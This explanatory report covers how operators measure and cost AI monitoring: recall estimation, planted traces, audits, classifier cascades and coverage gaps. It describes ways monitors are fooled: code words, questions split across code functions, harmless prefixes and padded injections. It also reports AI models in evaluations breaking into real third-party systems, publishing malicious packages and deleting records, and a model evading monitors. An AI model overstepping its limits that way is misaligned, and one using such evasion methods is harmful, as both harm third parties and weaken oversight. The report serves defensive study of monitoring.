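Reviewing the highest scores first works much better. If the scores follow the bell curves described above, the top 960 flags contain nearly six of the day's ten harmful traces. Only about one in 12,000 flags just above the threshold is a harmful trace, compared with one in 1,250 of all flags. The number of reviewers then effectively sets the threshold. But the method requires a monitor that gives graded scores and ranks the highest-scoring traces well, which a prompted monitor that answers only yes or no can't do.

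### How well people review flags

The best measurements of alert overload come from network security. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts received by the security team of an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The team's nine members received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. If they had divided 24,000 alerts among themselves over an eight-hour day, they could have spent about 11 seconds on each. From 2020, software handled some of the alerts automatically.

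Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to any successful attack, an even lower share than on the invented service. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the software correctly detected what it was looking for, but the activity had a legitimate reason. The security analysts interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic for *99% False Positives* (2022) attributed most of their false alarms to such triggers.

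An AI monitor that can't read the user's request can't distinguish deletions the user asked for from ones they didn't. Reviewers need to see the request too, and sometimes they need expert knowledge. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a bank's agent turns down a customer, and the reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

Not all security staff see false alarms as a serious problem. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 18 staff complained about the volume of alerts but weren't worried about false positives, perhaps because they had become quick at dismissing them. But staff who dismiss false alarms quickly may also dismiss a real one. Before the data breach at the retailer Target, the security team overlooked alerts that could have warned it.

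In the field study *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a working security centre judged real alarms from their own systems. They were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. If the invented service's reviewers were right 83% of the time about both harmful and harmless traces, each day they would dismiss one or two of the 8 harmful traces and escalate about 1,700 harmless ones. The study is small, and reviewers may judge one kind of trace better than the other, but an operator can't assume that human review is free of errors.

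Having several people judge the same item helps somewhat. At Pinterest, the majority verdict of three reviewers took three times the work of a single reviewer's verdict, but its recall was about 3 percentage points higher and its false-positive rate 1 to 2 points lower.

As described earlier, Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on training environments, even though real problems were common there. By spring 2026, according to Anthropic, faulty environments were turning up faster than its staff could filter or fix them. In April, the company froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, which it reinstated only after repairs. With that many real faults, the flags were presumably much more precise than the invented service's 0.08%, so an excess of false alarms is probably not the only reason reviewers dismiss correct flags.

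Dismissing a correct flag can have serious consequences. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model became willing to attack simulated computer systems to get a high score. Anthropic doesn't say how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed. An operator can estimate how often its own reviewers do this by having a second person recheck a sample of dismissed flags.

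### Planting test cases

The operator learns from the review how many flagged traces are harmful. To calculate recall, it also needs to know how many harmful traces the monitor missed, and none of those are in the review queue.

Planting test cases is the easiest way to measure misses. The operator writes, say, 100 harmful traces, mixes them into the traffic and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 80, its recall on traces of this kind is between 71% and 87%, with 95% confidence. If reviewers see the flagged traces without knowing they were planted, the test also measures how many correct flags the reviewers dismiss.

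The result is biased if the planted traces differ from real attacks. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs, and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of several commercial models. The detectors did about as well as chance, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52, although one had reached 0.999 on the synthetic runs. AgentDrift uses a different template for each category of run, and that detector had learned to recognise the templates. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless runs it trained on but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones.

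This bias usually makes recall look too high, especially if the monitor was trained on material similar to the planted traces. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither collection, still reached an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. But the test will understate recall if the planted attacks are much subtler than real ones.

Planted attacks also don't adapt to the monitor the way a real attacker can. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected text, the neural network's recall fell from 68% to zero, because the network relied partly on the length of tool results. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still work on the agent.

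### Comparing flags with independent reports

The operator can also check how many independently discovered incidents the monitor flagged. Yang and colleagues had forensic reports on 11 successful attacks from the period their alert data covered, and 4 of the attacks could not be detected from the network alerts. Recall was therefore at most 7 in 11, or 64%. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 31% to 89%, because there were so few attacks.

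As with OpenAI's comparison with employee reports, the result is too high if people mostly discover obvious incidents. It can also be too low as a measure of how well the monitor judges what it reads, because some reported incidents may have happened where the monitor couldn't see them. Those incidents should still count if the operator wants the end-to-end detection rate.

### Auditing unflagged traffic at random

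A random audit of unflagged traces avoids both problems, because nobody has to know in advance what harm looks like or where it occurs. It works well for common faults. If 2% of traces are faulty and the monitor has 80% recall, an audit of 10,000 unflagged traces finds about 41 faulty ones, which is enough to estimate recall to within about 5 percentage points.

The same audit is almost useless for the service's rare harmful traces. The monitor misses two a day among nearly 10 million unflagged traces, so an audit of 10,000 would contain 0.002 of them on average. If the audit finds none, then by the rule of three the monitor could still be missing about 3,000 a day, and its recall could be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%. Human reviewers would have to audit an average of 5 million traces to find one miss, which would take more than 400,000 hours at five minutes per trace.

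A random audit is unbiased only if the auditor recognises harm correctly. If the auditor is a language model with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it will wrongly flag about ten harmless traces as misses in an audit of 10,000, and people will have to check them. If it overlooks the same kinds of harm as the monitor, the audit will overestimate the monitor's recall.

*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) also finds random sampling inefficient when the category of interest is extremely rare. It recommends labelling examples in batches and using the results of each batch to choose the next.

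### Weighting an audit and correcting for it

Pinterest's risk-weighted sampling makes better use of a limited number of labels. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, the estimator that corrects for the unequal chances of selection is

**estimated prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)**

where the sums run over the sampled posts, C is a post's number of views, Y is 1 if the post breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and p is its chance of selection in a single draw. For AI traces, each of which counts once, C is 1.

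For example, an operator selects traces in proportion to their risk scores and draws four, with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Only the first is harmful. Weighting each trace by the inverse of its score gives weights of 2, 2, 4 and 10, which add up to 18. The harmful trace has a weight of 2, so the estimated prevalence is 2/18, or about 11%. The unweighted estimate would be 1/4, or 25%, which doesn't account for the operator choosing risky traces more often.

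Pinterest calculates a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the weighted results. For the four traces, the interval is 11% plus or minus 27 percentage points, so a useful estimate needs far more traces. Unequal weights also make a sample less informative. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 18²/124, or 2.6, so the four traces are about as informative as 2.6 equally weighted ones.

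The estimate also depends on correct labels. Before Pinterest uses a language model to measure a type of violation, it checks the model against labels from policy experts and against the majority verdict of three people. Afterwards, people regularly recheck a random part of the sample, drawn with the same weights. These checks are necessary because models can differ a lot. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 percentage points higher than a single human reviewer's, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower.

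Pinterest corrects for label errors in its estimates once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. If prevalence rises suddenly, Pinterest relabels the same posts and has experts check the violations that most influence the result.

The 46% narrower confidence interval mentioned earlier comes from a simulation with 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke the rules. Weighting by risk score raised the number of violations in a sample of 10,000 from about 50 to 190. Without weighting, Pinterest would need about 3.4 times as many labels to get the same precision. But the simulated risk scores were very accurate, averaging 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for other posts. When the researchers made the scores much less accurate, the interval became 63% wider.

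An operator can apply the same weighting to unflagged traces to estimate its monitor's recall. The monitor's own scores are poorly suited to this, because every unflagged trace scored below the threshold, and a trace that the monitor missed completely may have one of the lowest scores. Scores from a different kind of monitor should work better.

Suppose the invented service's operator does this for thirty days. Its monitor has flagged 240 harmful traces and missed 60, but the operator doesn't know how many it missed. A second monitor scores the roughly 300 million unflagged traces. The operator audits one in ten of the 3 million with the highest scores and one in a thousand of the rest. If 40 of the missed traces are in the high-scoring group, the audit finds 4 of them on average. Each represents 10 traces, so the operator estimates 40 missed traces and a recall of 240/280, or 86%.

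The other 20 missed traces are in the low-scoring group, and there is a 98% chance that the audit finds none of them. In the remaining 2% of cases, it almost always finds just one, which counts as 1,000 missed traces in the estimate and lowers the estimated recall to about 19%. The estimated number of missed traces is correct on average across audits, but nearly every audit makes the monitor look slightly better than it is. If the audit finds nothing in the low-scoring group, there could still be about 3,000 missed traces there by the rule of three, which would mean a recall of only 7%.

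For harm this rare, a random audit of practical size can't show whether recall is 80% or 60%, but it can reveal a more common kind of harm that both monitors miss. If the low-scoring group contained 30,000 traces of such harm a month, the audit would include about 30 of them. Planted cases and reports cover only harm that someone has thought of or noticed. An operator that monitors all its traffic therefore still needs people or a different kind of monitor to judge a random sample of the unflagged traffic.

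## Costing full coverage and reducing the cost

Running the prompted monitor on every trace from the invented service costs $20,000 a day. The operator also has to store the traces and review the flags, and a monitor that blocks will delay users and wrongly refuse some of them. An operator can avoid most of the monitor's cost by having a much cheaper classifier choose which traces it reads, but the classifier will overlook some harm.

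### The items on the bill

The main technical cost is inference, the computation needed to run the monitor. Storing text is cheap by comparison. If the average trace is 20,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token, the invented service produces 800 gigabytes of text a day. At an illustrative $0.02 per gigabyte a month, keeping the last thirty days costs about $16 a day. Saving activations, so that a new probe could search old traces, is far more expensive. With 4,096 activations per token and two bytes for each, a single layer would produce about 1.6 million gigabytes a day, and keeping thirty days of it would cost about $33,000 a day. That is more than the monitor costs, so it makes sense to run probes while the deployed model is working and save only their scores.

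Review can also cost more than the monitor. At $30 an hour, the 830 hours of daily review calculated earlier come to about $25,000.

Blocking also subjects users to delays and false alarms. If a monitor takes one second to check each of an agent's 30 tool calls, the run takes 30 seconds longer. False alarms from an offline monitor waste reviewers' time, but those from a blocking monitor stop people who have done nothing wrong, about 10,000 times a day on the invented service.

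### Why rereading a trace costs so much

Pramod and colleagues give a formula for the inference cost of monitoring one trace. Let p_in be the price of a token that the monitor reads, p_out the price of a token that it writes, and S the number of times it repeats each verdict so that the operator can average the results. Then

**cost per trace = p_in × (tokens read) + p_out × S × (tokens written)**

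Both token counts are totals over all the points in the trace at which the monitor gives a score.

The table applies the formula to a run of 68 equally long messages totaling 20,000 tokens. The assumed prices are $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, and each verdict is assumed to be 50 tokens long. The last column shows the daily cost if all 10 million traces were like this one.

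| What the monitor does | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per trace | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole trace once, at the end | 20,000 | 50 | $0.002 | $20,000 |
| Reads each message once, by itself | 20,000 | 3,400 | $0.003 | $34,000 |
| Rereads the whole conversation at every message | 690,000 | 3,400 | $0.070 | $700,000 |
| Does the same and averages five verdicts | 690,000 | 17,000 | $0.076 | $760,000 |
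| Does the same, with ten times as much written reasoning | 690,000 | 170,000 | $0.137 | $1.4 million |

The monitor in the third row reads the first message 68 times, the second 67 times and so on, which is why it reads roughly 34 times as much text as a monitor that reads each message once. For n equally long messages, this ratio is (n + 1)/2, so doubling the length of a run doubles the cost of reading it once but roughly quadruples the cost of rereading it at every message.

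A monitor's written reasoning can cost even more than rereading. According to Pramod and colleagues, asking a monitor to reason step by step makes its output 10 to 100 times as long. If the output were 100 times as long, the monitor in the last row would cost about $7.5 million a day.

The formula doesn't count the monitor's instructions, which the monitor also has to read each time. If they are 1,000 tokens long, a monitor that judges 68 messages separately reads 68,000 tokens of instructions, more than three times the length of the trace.

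Operators rarely have to pay the full price of rereading. Many monitors score only the agent's messages, which reduces the number of readings. Caching also stores the monitor's work on earlier text, so only the new message needs full processing. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, rereading the run at every message costs the equivalent of 87,000 full-price tokens instead of 690,000. The lower figure is still more than four times the cost of reading the run once.

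Another option is to reread the conversation only at every tenth message and at the end, which takes about 82,000 tokens without caching. The monitor still reads every action, but it may read a harmful one up to nine messages late. Much of the rereading is needed only if the monitor has to be able to block actions, since an offline monitor can wait for the run to finish and read it once.

### A cheap monitor in front of an expensive one

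In a cascade, a cheap monitor reads everything and passes suspicious traces to a more expensive one. Suppose a first stage on the invented service passes on 1% of the traffic, including 90% of the harmful traces. The prompted monitor then reads 100,000 traces a day, which costs $200. It receives 9 of the day's 10 harmful traces and, if the two monitors' errors are independent, flags 80% of those, or 7.2.

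Reading a random 1% of the traffic would also cost $200, but the monitor would flag only 0.08 harmful traces a day on average.

| What the prompted monitor reads | Cost of the prompted monitor | Harmful traces flagged per day | End-to-end detection rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $20,000 | 8 | 80% | 10,000 |
| The 1% chosen by the first stage | $200 | 7.2 | 72% | 100 |
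| A random 1% | $200 | 0.08 | 0.8% | 100 |

For the same spending on the prompted monitor, the cascade finds 90 times as much harm as random sampling. That factor is the first stage's recall divided by the share of traffic it passes on (0.9/0.01). If the first stage did no better than chance, the factor would be one.

The $200 doesn't include the first stage, which has to read all 10 million traces. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of reading a trace in each stage and e is the share passed on, then

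**cost of a cascade per trace = c₁ + e × c₂**

A first-stage activation probe that costs a ten-thousandth as much as the prompted monitor adds $2 a day, for a total of $202. A small language model that costs a third as much as the monitor adds about $6,700, for a total of about $6,900. With the small model, passing fewer traces to the second stage would hardly reduce the total, because the first stage accounts for 97% of it. The cascade would still be worth the money, since spending the same amount on random sampling would cover about 34% of the traffic and find only 27% of the harm.

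The two monitors' errors probably won't be independent. If the monitors miss the same kinds of harm, the cascade's detection rate is higher than 72%. It reaches 80%, the same as full coverage, if the prompted monitor would have missed every harmful trace that the first stage drops (one in ten). If the prompted monitor would have caught all of those traces, the rate falls to 70%.

Shared misses therefore don't make a cascade worse than its second stage alone, but they limit what the operator can gain by adjusting the cascade. If both monitors overlook the same two traces in ten, passing more traffic to the second stage won't find them.

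Correlated errors between the two monitors can increase the number of false alarms. The figure of 100 a day holds only if the prompted monitor flags 0.1% of the harmless traces it receives, but traces that another monitor has already selected are probably harder to judge. If the prompted monitor flags 2% of them, reviewers receive about 2,000 false alarms a day. In the worst case, the 100,000 selected traces include all 10,000 harmless ones that the prompted monitor would have flagged at full coverage. The operator then still saves almost all of the inference cost, but reviewers have just as many false alarms to check as they would at full coverage.

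An attacker also has to fool only one of the two monitors, and the first stage is likely to be the easier one.

### Activation probes as the first stage

It is hard for a cheap classifier to pass on only 1% of traffic and still capture 90% of the harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes as first filters for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, using activations from Llama 3.3 70B.

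At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model detected 55%. If a first stage with 43% recall passed traces to the invented service's prompted monitor, the end-to-end detection rate would be about 34%, assuming independent errors. That is far better than the 0.8% from random sampling at nearly the same cost, but less than half the rate from full coverage.

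Passing on more traffic would raise the first stage's recall. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that false-positive rates of 20% to 40% can be acceptable in a first filter, because a false alarm only triggers a second check. For the invented service, passing on 20% to 40% of the traffic would cost $4,000 to $8,000 a day.

The researchers estimate that their probes need about a millionth of the computing that a language-model monitor does, if the deployed model's activations are already available. But the cascades they tested still needed a third to a half as much computing as the language model alone to reach the same accuracy. One cascade matched a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model by sending it 40% of the conversations. It therefore used about 40% of the computing needed to run that model on every conversation, and a probe that needed even less computing would have made no difference.

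Their cascade sends the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the middle of the ranking to a second monitor, then averages the two monitors' scores. This makes sense for their test sets, because half the conversations are high-stakes and the difficult cases are therefore near the middle. It would fail on the invented service, where only one trace in a million is harmful. The middle of that ranking is ordinary harmless traffic, so a useful first stage has to send on traces near the top.

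Hand-written tests showed that wording can easily mislead a probe. The probe gave a high score to a harmless question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and the score fell when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. An attacker could put a harmless request first to keep a harmful one from reaching the expensive monitor.

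Kramár and colleagues report much larger savings for cyber misuse. They put their selected probe in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the prompts with clearly high or low scores, and Flash classified only the uncertain ones. This cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost. The same ratio would reduce the invented service's bill from $20,000 to $400 a day.

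Sending about 8% of the prompts to Flash produced a lower error than either classifier alone. Beyond the best point, sending more prompts increased the error because the probe was better than Flash at detecting some kinds of attack. The margins of error overlap for most of these settings, so the evidence is stronger for a large saving than for better accuracy. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every budget, even though the cost calculated for Pro excluded the reasoning it writes.

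The ratio of a probe's cost to a language model's depends on the sizes of the probe and the model it replaces. Whether it is a ten-thousandth, the upper limit in their estimate, or a millionth hardly matters in practice. On the invented service, the first stage would cost $2 a day at a ten-thousandth and two cents at a millionth. The share of traffic that the first stage passes on affects the bill much more.

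### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two accounts of classifiers that check all of a model's traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing prompts that get a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field. The first account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describes classifiers trained on examples that language models generate from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

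This system uses two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the reply after every token, so users can read the reply as the model writes it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply. The connection between classifier and model can also fail, and during testing a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the classifiers add 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on the cost per token on a random sample of Claude.ai queries and assuming an efficient implementation with caching. The classifiers also refused an additional 0.38% of conversations, which is only about 19 in the sample of 5,000. On the invented service, the same rate would block 38,000 traces a day.

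Human attackers tested a different system from the one with these costs. They spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an Anthropic prototype built on a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no participant's report answered all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would make it useless as a product. The cheaper system, to which the 23.7% figure applies, used classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, the protected model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

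*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the successor. It reports that attackers could get past classifiers that read prompts and replies separately. One method scatters a forbidden question across several functions in code and asks the model to put it back together. Another gets the model to use code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looks harmless by itself. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more than the two separate classifiers, and most of the later work went into reducing that cost.

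The table compares the four systems in the paper. A serious weakness is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | How it works | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 test queries |
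| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier passes about 10% to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system | A probe passes about 5.5% to an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The price of the first stage matters because that stage accounts for 77% of the two-stage cascade's cost. The small classifier reads everything and costs about a third as much to run as the large one, which reads a tenth of the traffic. For every dollar that full coverage with the large classifier would cost, the cascade spends about 33 cents on the first stage and 10 cents on the second. The cascade explains only part of the saving over the original exchange classifier, because an updated version of the large classifier, used alone, already cost a third as much as the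 original.

In the production system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's own activations replaces the small classifier. It scores each exchange while the model writes, averaging over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't stop a reply. When the probe sends an exchange to the second stage, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the score from a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 (45%).

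Cunningham and colleagues found that the two ordinary classifiers' scores resembled each other more than the probe's scores resembled the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier therefore caught more attacks than either could alone. Karne found little benefit from combining monitors in the tests described earlier, but he used different monitors and requests worded to seem harmless. An operator would have to measure the benefit on its own traffic.

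The relative cost of 3.5 means 3.5% of the cost of the last-generation classifiers, not of the cost of running Claude. If those classifiers added 23.7% to Claude's running cost, as the 2025 system did, the new system would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the last-generation system in the comparison used a different pair of classifiers. The paper's headline claim of a 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The reduction from the last generation is about 29-fold.

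The fall in refusals is also smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but the last-generation system in their table refused only 0.073%. The production system's rate of 0.05% is also slightly higher than the two-stage cascade's 0.036%. For the invented service, these two rates would mean 5,000 and 3,600 blocked traces a day. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran on live traffic without affecting users.

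Such an average can hide a much higher rate for some users. In the 2025 tests, wrongful refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and the newer probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. If 1% of queries were about chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that one in twenty chemistry queries was refused.

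The evidence that the cheapest system is also the most robust is weaker. Attackers found only one serious weakness in it, but they made fewer attempts. If it were no better than the exchange classifier, the same number of attempts would find at most one weakness about half the time. Even a system as weak as the last generation would do this well about 12% of the time. A safer conclusion is that Anthropic made the system much cheaper without making it noticeably easier to break.

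### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, which documents the agent's tests and safeguards, describes a blocking monitor that runs on all of the agent's traffic. The monitor checks user messages, calls to external tools and the final reply. A fast classifier first picks out content about biology. Only that content goes to a reasoning model, which identifies the category of biological threat, if any, and decides whether the user may see the content.

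The subject filter had 96% recall and about 74% precision on material that resembled production traffic. The reasoning model had 84% recall and 65% precision on a deliberately difficult test set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

The product of the two recall figures, about 80%, isn't the system's end-to-end detection rate. The filter recognises 96% of all biology content, most of which is harmless, and attackers may disguise their requests to get past it. But the reasoning model would probably do better on typical dangerous requests than on the test cases, which were chosen for their difficulty. Account-level checks and the model's own refusals also stop some harm that these percentages don't include.

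The cost of this design depends on how much of the traffic is about the subject. If 3% of traffic were about biology and the filter's precision stayed at 74%, the reasoning model would read about 3.9% of all traffic. On the invented service, that would cost about $780 a day at the prompted monitor's price, plus the cost of the filter. A subject filter sends on a lot of harmless biology, but it also sends on dangerous requests presented as ordinary homework, which a filter that looks for bad intent could miss, because those requests are still about biology.

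Monitoring for unauthorised actions by an agent can't be limited to certain subjects, because an agent can delete the wrong files while working on anything. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all external use of that model that involves tools for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost". The card's overview doesn't give the amount. It reports that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks.

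### Which cost figures outsiders can check

The companies that built the monitors for Claude and Gemini measured the reported cost reductions themselves. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements because the probes need activations that neither company makes available. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system, but such attacks test whether the classifiers can be fooled, not what they cost to run. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent gives accuracy figures for its biology monitor but not its running cost.

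McKenzie and colleagues published their code and data and used open models, so others can check their results. Their cascade also has the smallest reported saving, a factor of two to three. The larger figures may still be right, since the tasks and second-stage models differ, but an operator shouldn't budget for a 40-fold or 50-fold saving measured on different traffic.

The most important number is how much ordinary traffic the first stage passes to the second, and an operator can easily measure it. The operator can run the first stage on a day of its own traffic, mixed with planted harmful traces, without blocking anything. It can then set the threshold so that 90% of the planted traces pass, and count the ordinary traffic that passes with them.

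## Finding unmonitored traffic and searching stored records

An operator that runs a monitor on every trace in its logs can report 100% coverage even if some of its traffic never reaches the logs, because coverage is usually calculated as a share of the traffic the operator knows about. Suppose the invented service's monitor reads all 10 million traces a day from the public product, but contractors who rate the model's answers produce another 400,000 a day on a platform that nobody connected to the monitor. Actual coverage is then 96%. If the contractors' traffic contains 5 harmful traces a day in addition to the 10 in the public product's traffic, the monitor flags 8 out of 15, and the end-to-end detection rate is 53% instead of 80%.

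The figure also depends on the unit. If agent runs make up 5% of a service's traces but 60% of its tokens, an operator that monitors everything except those runs covers 95% of the traces but only 40% of the tokens.

### Comparing monitored traffic with served traffic

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which it had overlooked traffic or lost a classifier's flags. They suggest a procedure with four steps:

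1. List every route to the model. Besides the public products, these may include staff tools, evaluations, training environments, contractors' platforms, outside testers and the subagents that other agents start.
2. For each route, compare the number of tokens that the servers handled with the number that the monitor read.
3. Send a planted harmful trace down each route and check that the flag reaches a reviewer.
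4. If a gap appears, search the stored records for the whole period in which it was open.

The second step needs a count that doesn't come from the logs. Billing records could provide one, but they leave out unbilled internal use. Counters on the servers that run the model are better, because every token passes through those servers. The operator should count each token only once, since a monitor that rereads an agent's run at every step would otherwise seem to cover more than 100% of it.

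The table shows what the comparison might look like for one day on the invented service, in billions of tokens.

| Route | Served | Read by the monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 200 | 199 | 99.5% |
| Internal agents | 6 | 5.9 | 98% |
| Contractor platform | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 208 | 204.9 | 98.5% |

Repeated requests and late log entries could easily explain a difference of one or two percent in the total, so an operator that checked only the bottom row might never discover that it wasn't monitoring the contractors. The comparison can also reveal a route missing from the list if that route uses the same servers, because the servers' total will then be higher than the sum of the listed routes.

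Token counts can match even when the monitor's flags get lost, so the third step tests the whole path from the model to the reviewer. A simpler daily check is to count the flags from each route. At the example's false-positive rate of 0.1%, the contractors' 400,000 traces would produce about 400 false alarms a day, so a day without flags would mean that something had broken.

### Anthropic's contractor platforms

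Anthropic uses outside contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers. It first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms the contractors used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the figures from the company's August Risk Report. Over that period, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models, or some 400,000 a day. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for.

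The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. The Next Web writes that the classifiers didn't run on this traffic, but it also quotes the Risk Report's statement that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated". That wording suggests that the classifiers may have run and that the system discarded their results. If so, comparing token counts would have shown nothing wrong, and only testing the flags would have revealed the gap.

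Somebody could have noticed the missing flags, because red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, were sending harmful requests through these platforms. A later review found 1,197 high-risk transcripts, more than 100 a month. Even if classifiers flagged only a tenth of such transcripts, a month without any flags would be very unlikely. But Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not treat the platforms as a source of risk, so any list of platforms to check for missing flags would probably have left them out.

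The review was possible because the raw transcripts still existed. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent, with instructions to flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

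Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the same information could serve legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the reasoning, serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks.

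The conversations' short length is weaker evidence than it seems. The average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges over the eleven months, enough for a long project split across short conversations. A review that judged each transcript separately could miss such a project.

Some of the red-teaming transcripts may also have come from real attackers. The Risk Report concedes that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have found work with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Dangerous requests from such a person would look like part of the job. If a random sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts is harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be malicious, at 95% confidence. Sonnet 5 also searched only what people had written, not the models' replies, so it may have missed indirectly worded requests like those that most of Karne's monitors missed.

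Anthropic concludes that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low".

Anthropic also learned in April of an unapproved route. After an outside tip, it confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The key worked for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. A list of approved routes would not have included this one, but the server counts might have shown that contractors were using a model none of their assignments called for.

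### Four break-ins among 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows how much the result depends on which records a search includes. All four known incidents happened in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did. Anthropic counts seven runs in the four incidents, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work:

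- Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
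- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), it gained administrator access, altered settings and read personal information. It had tried to abandon the task after finding that it couldn't reach its target.

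Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations. thezvi treats all of these runs as having had internet access, but Anthropic says only that it believed Claude could have had it. To save time, the company used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The agent missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and this batch included the January incident. Staff found the batch in August while gathering records for METR.

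Before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, Casar had complained that the company hadn't fully answered his questions about the 141,006 runs. He wanted to know which period, models and types of evaluation they covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. The count of three was correct for the transcripts Anthropic had searched, but those transcripts didn't include all the evaluations with internet access.

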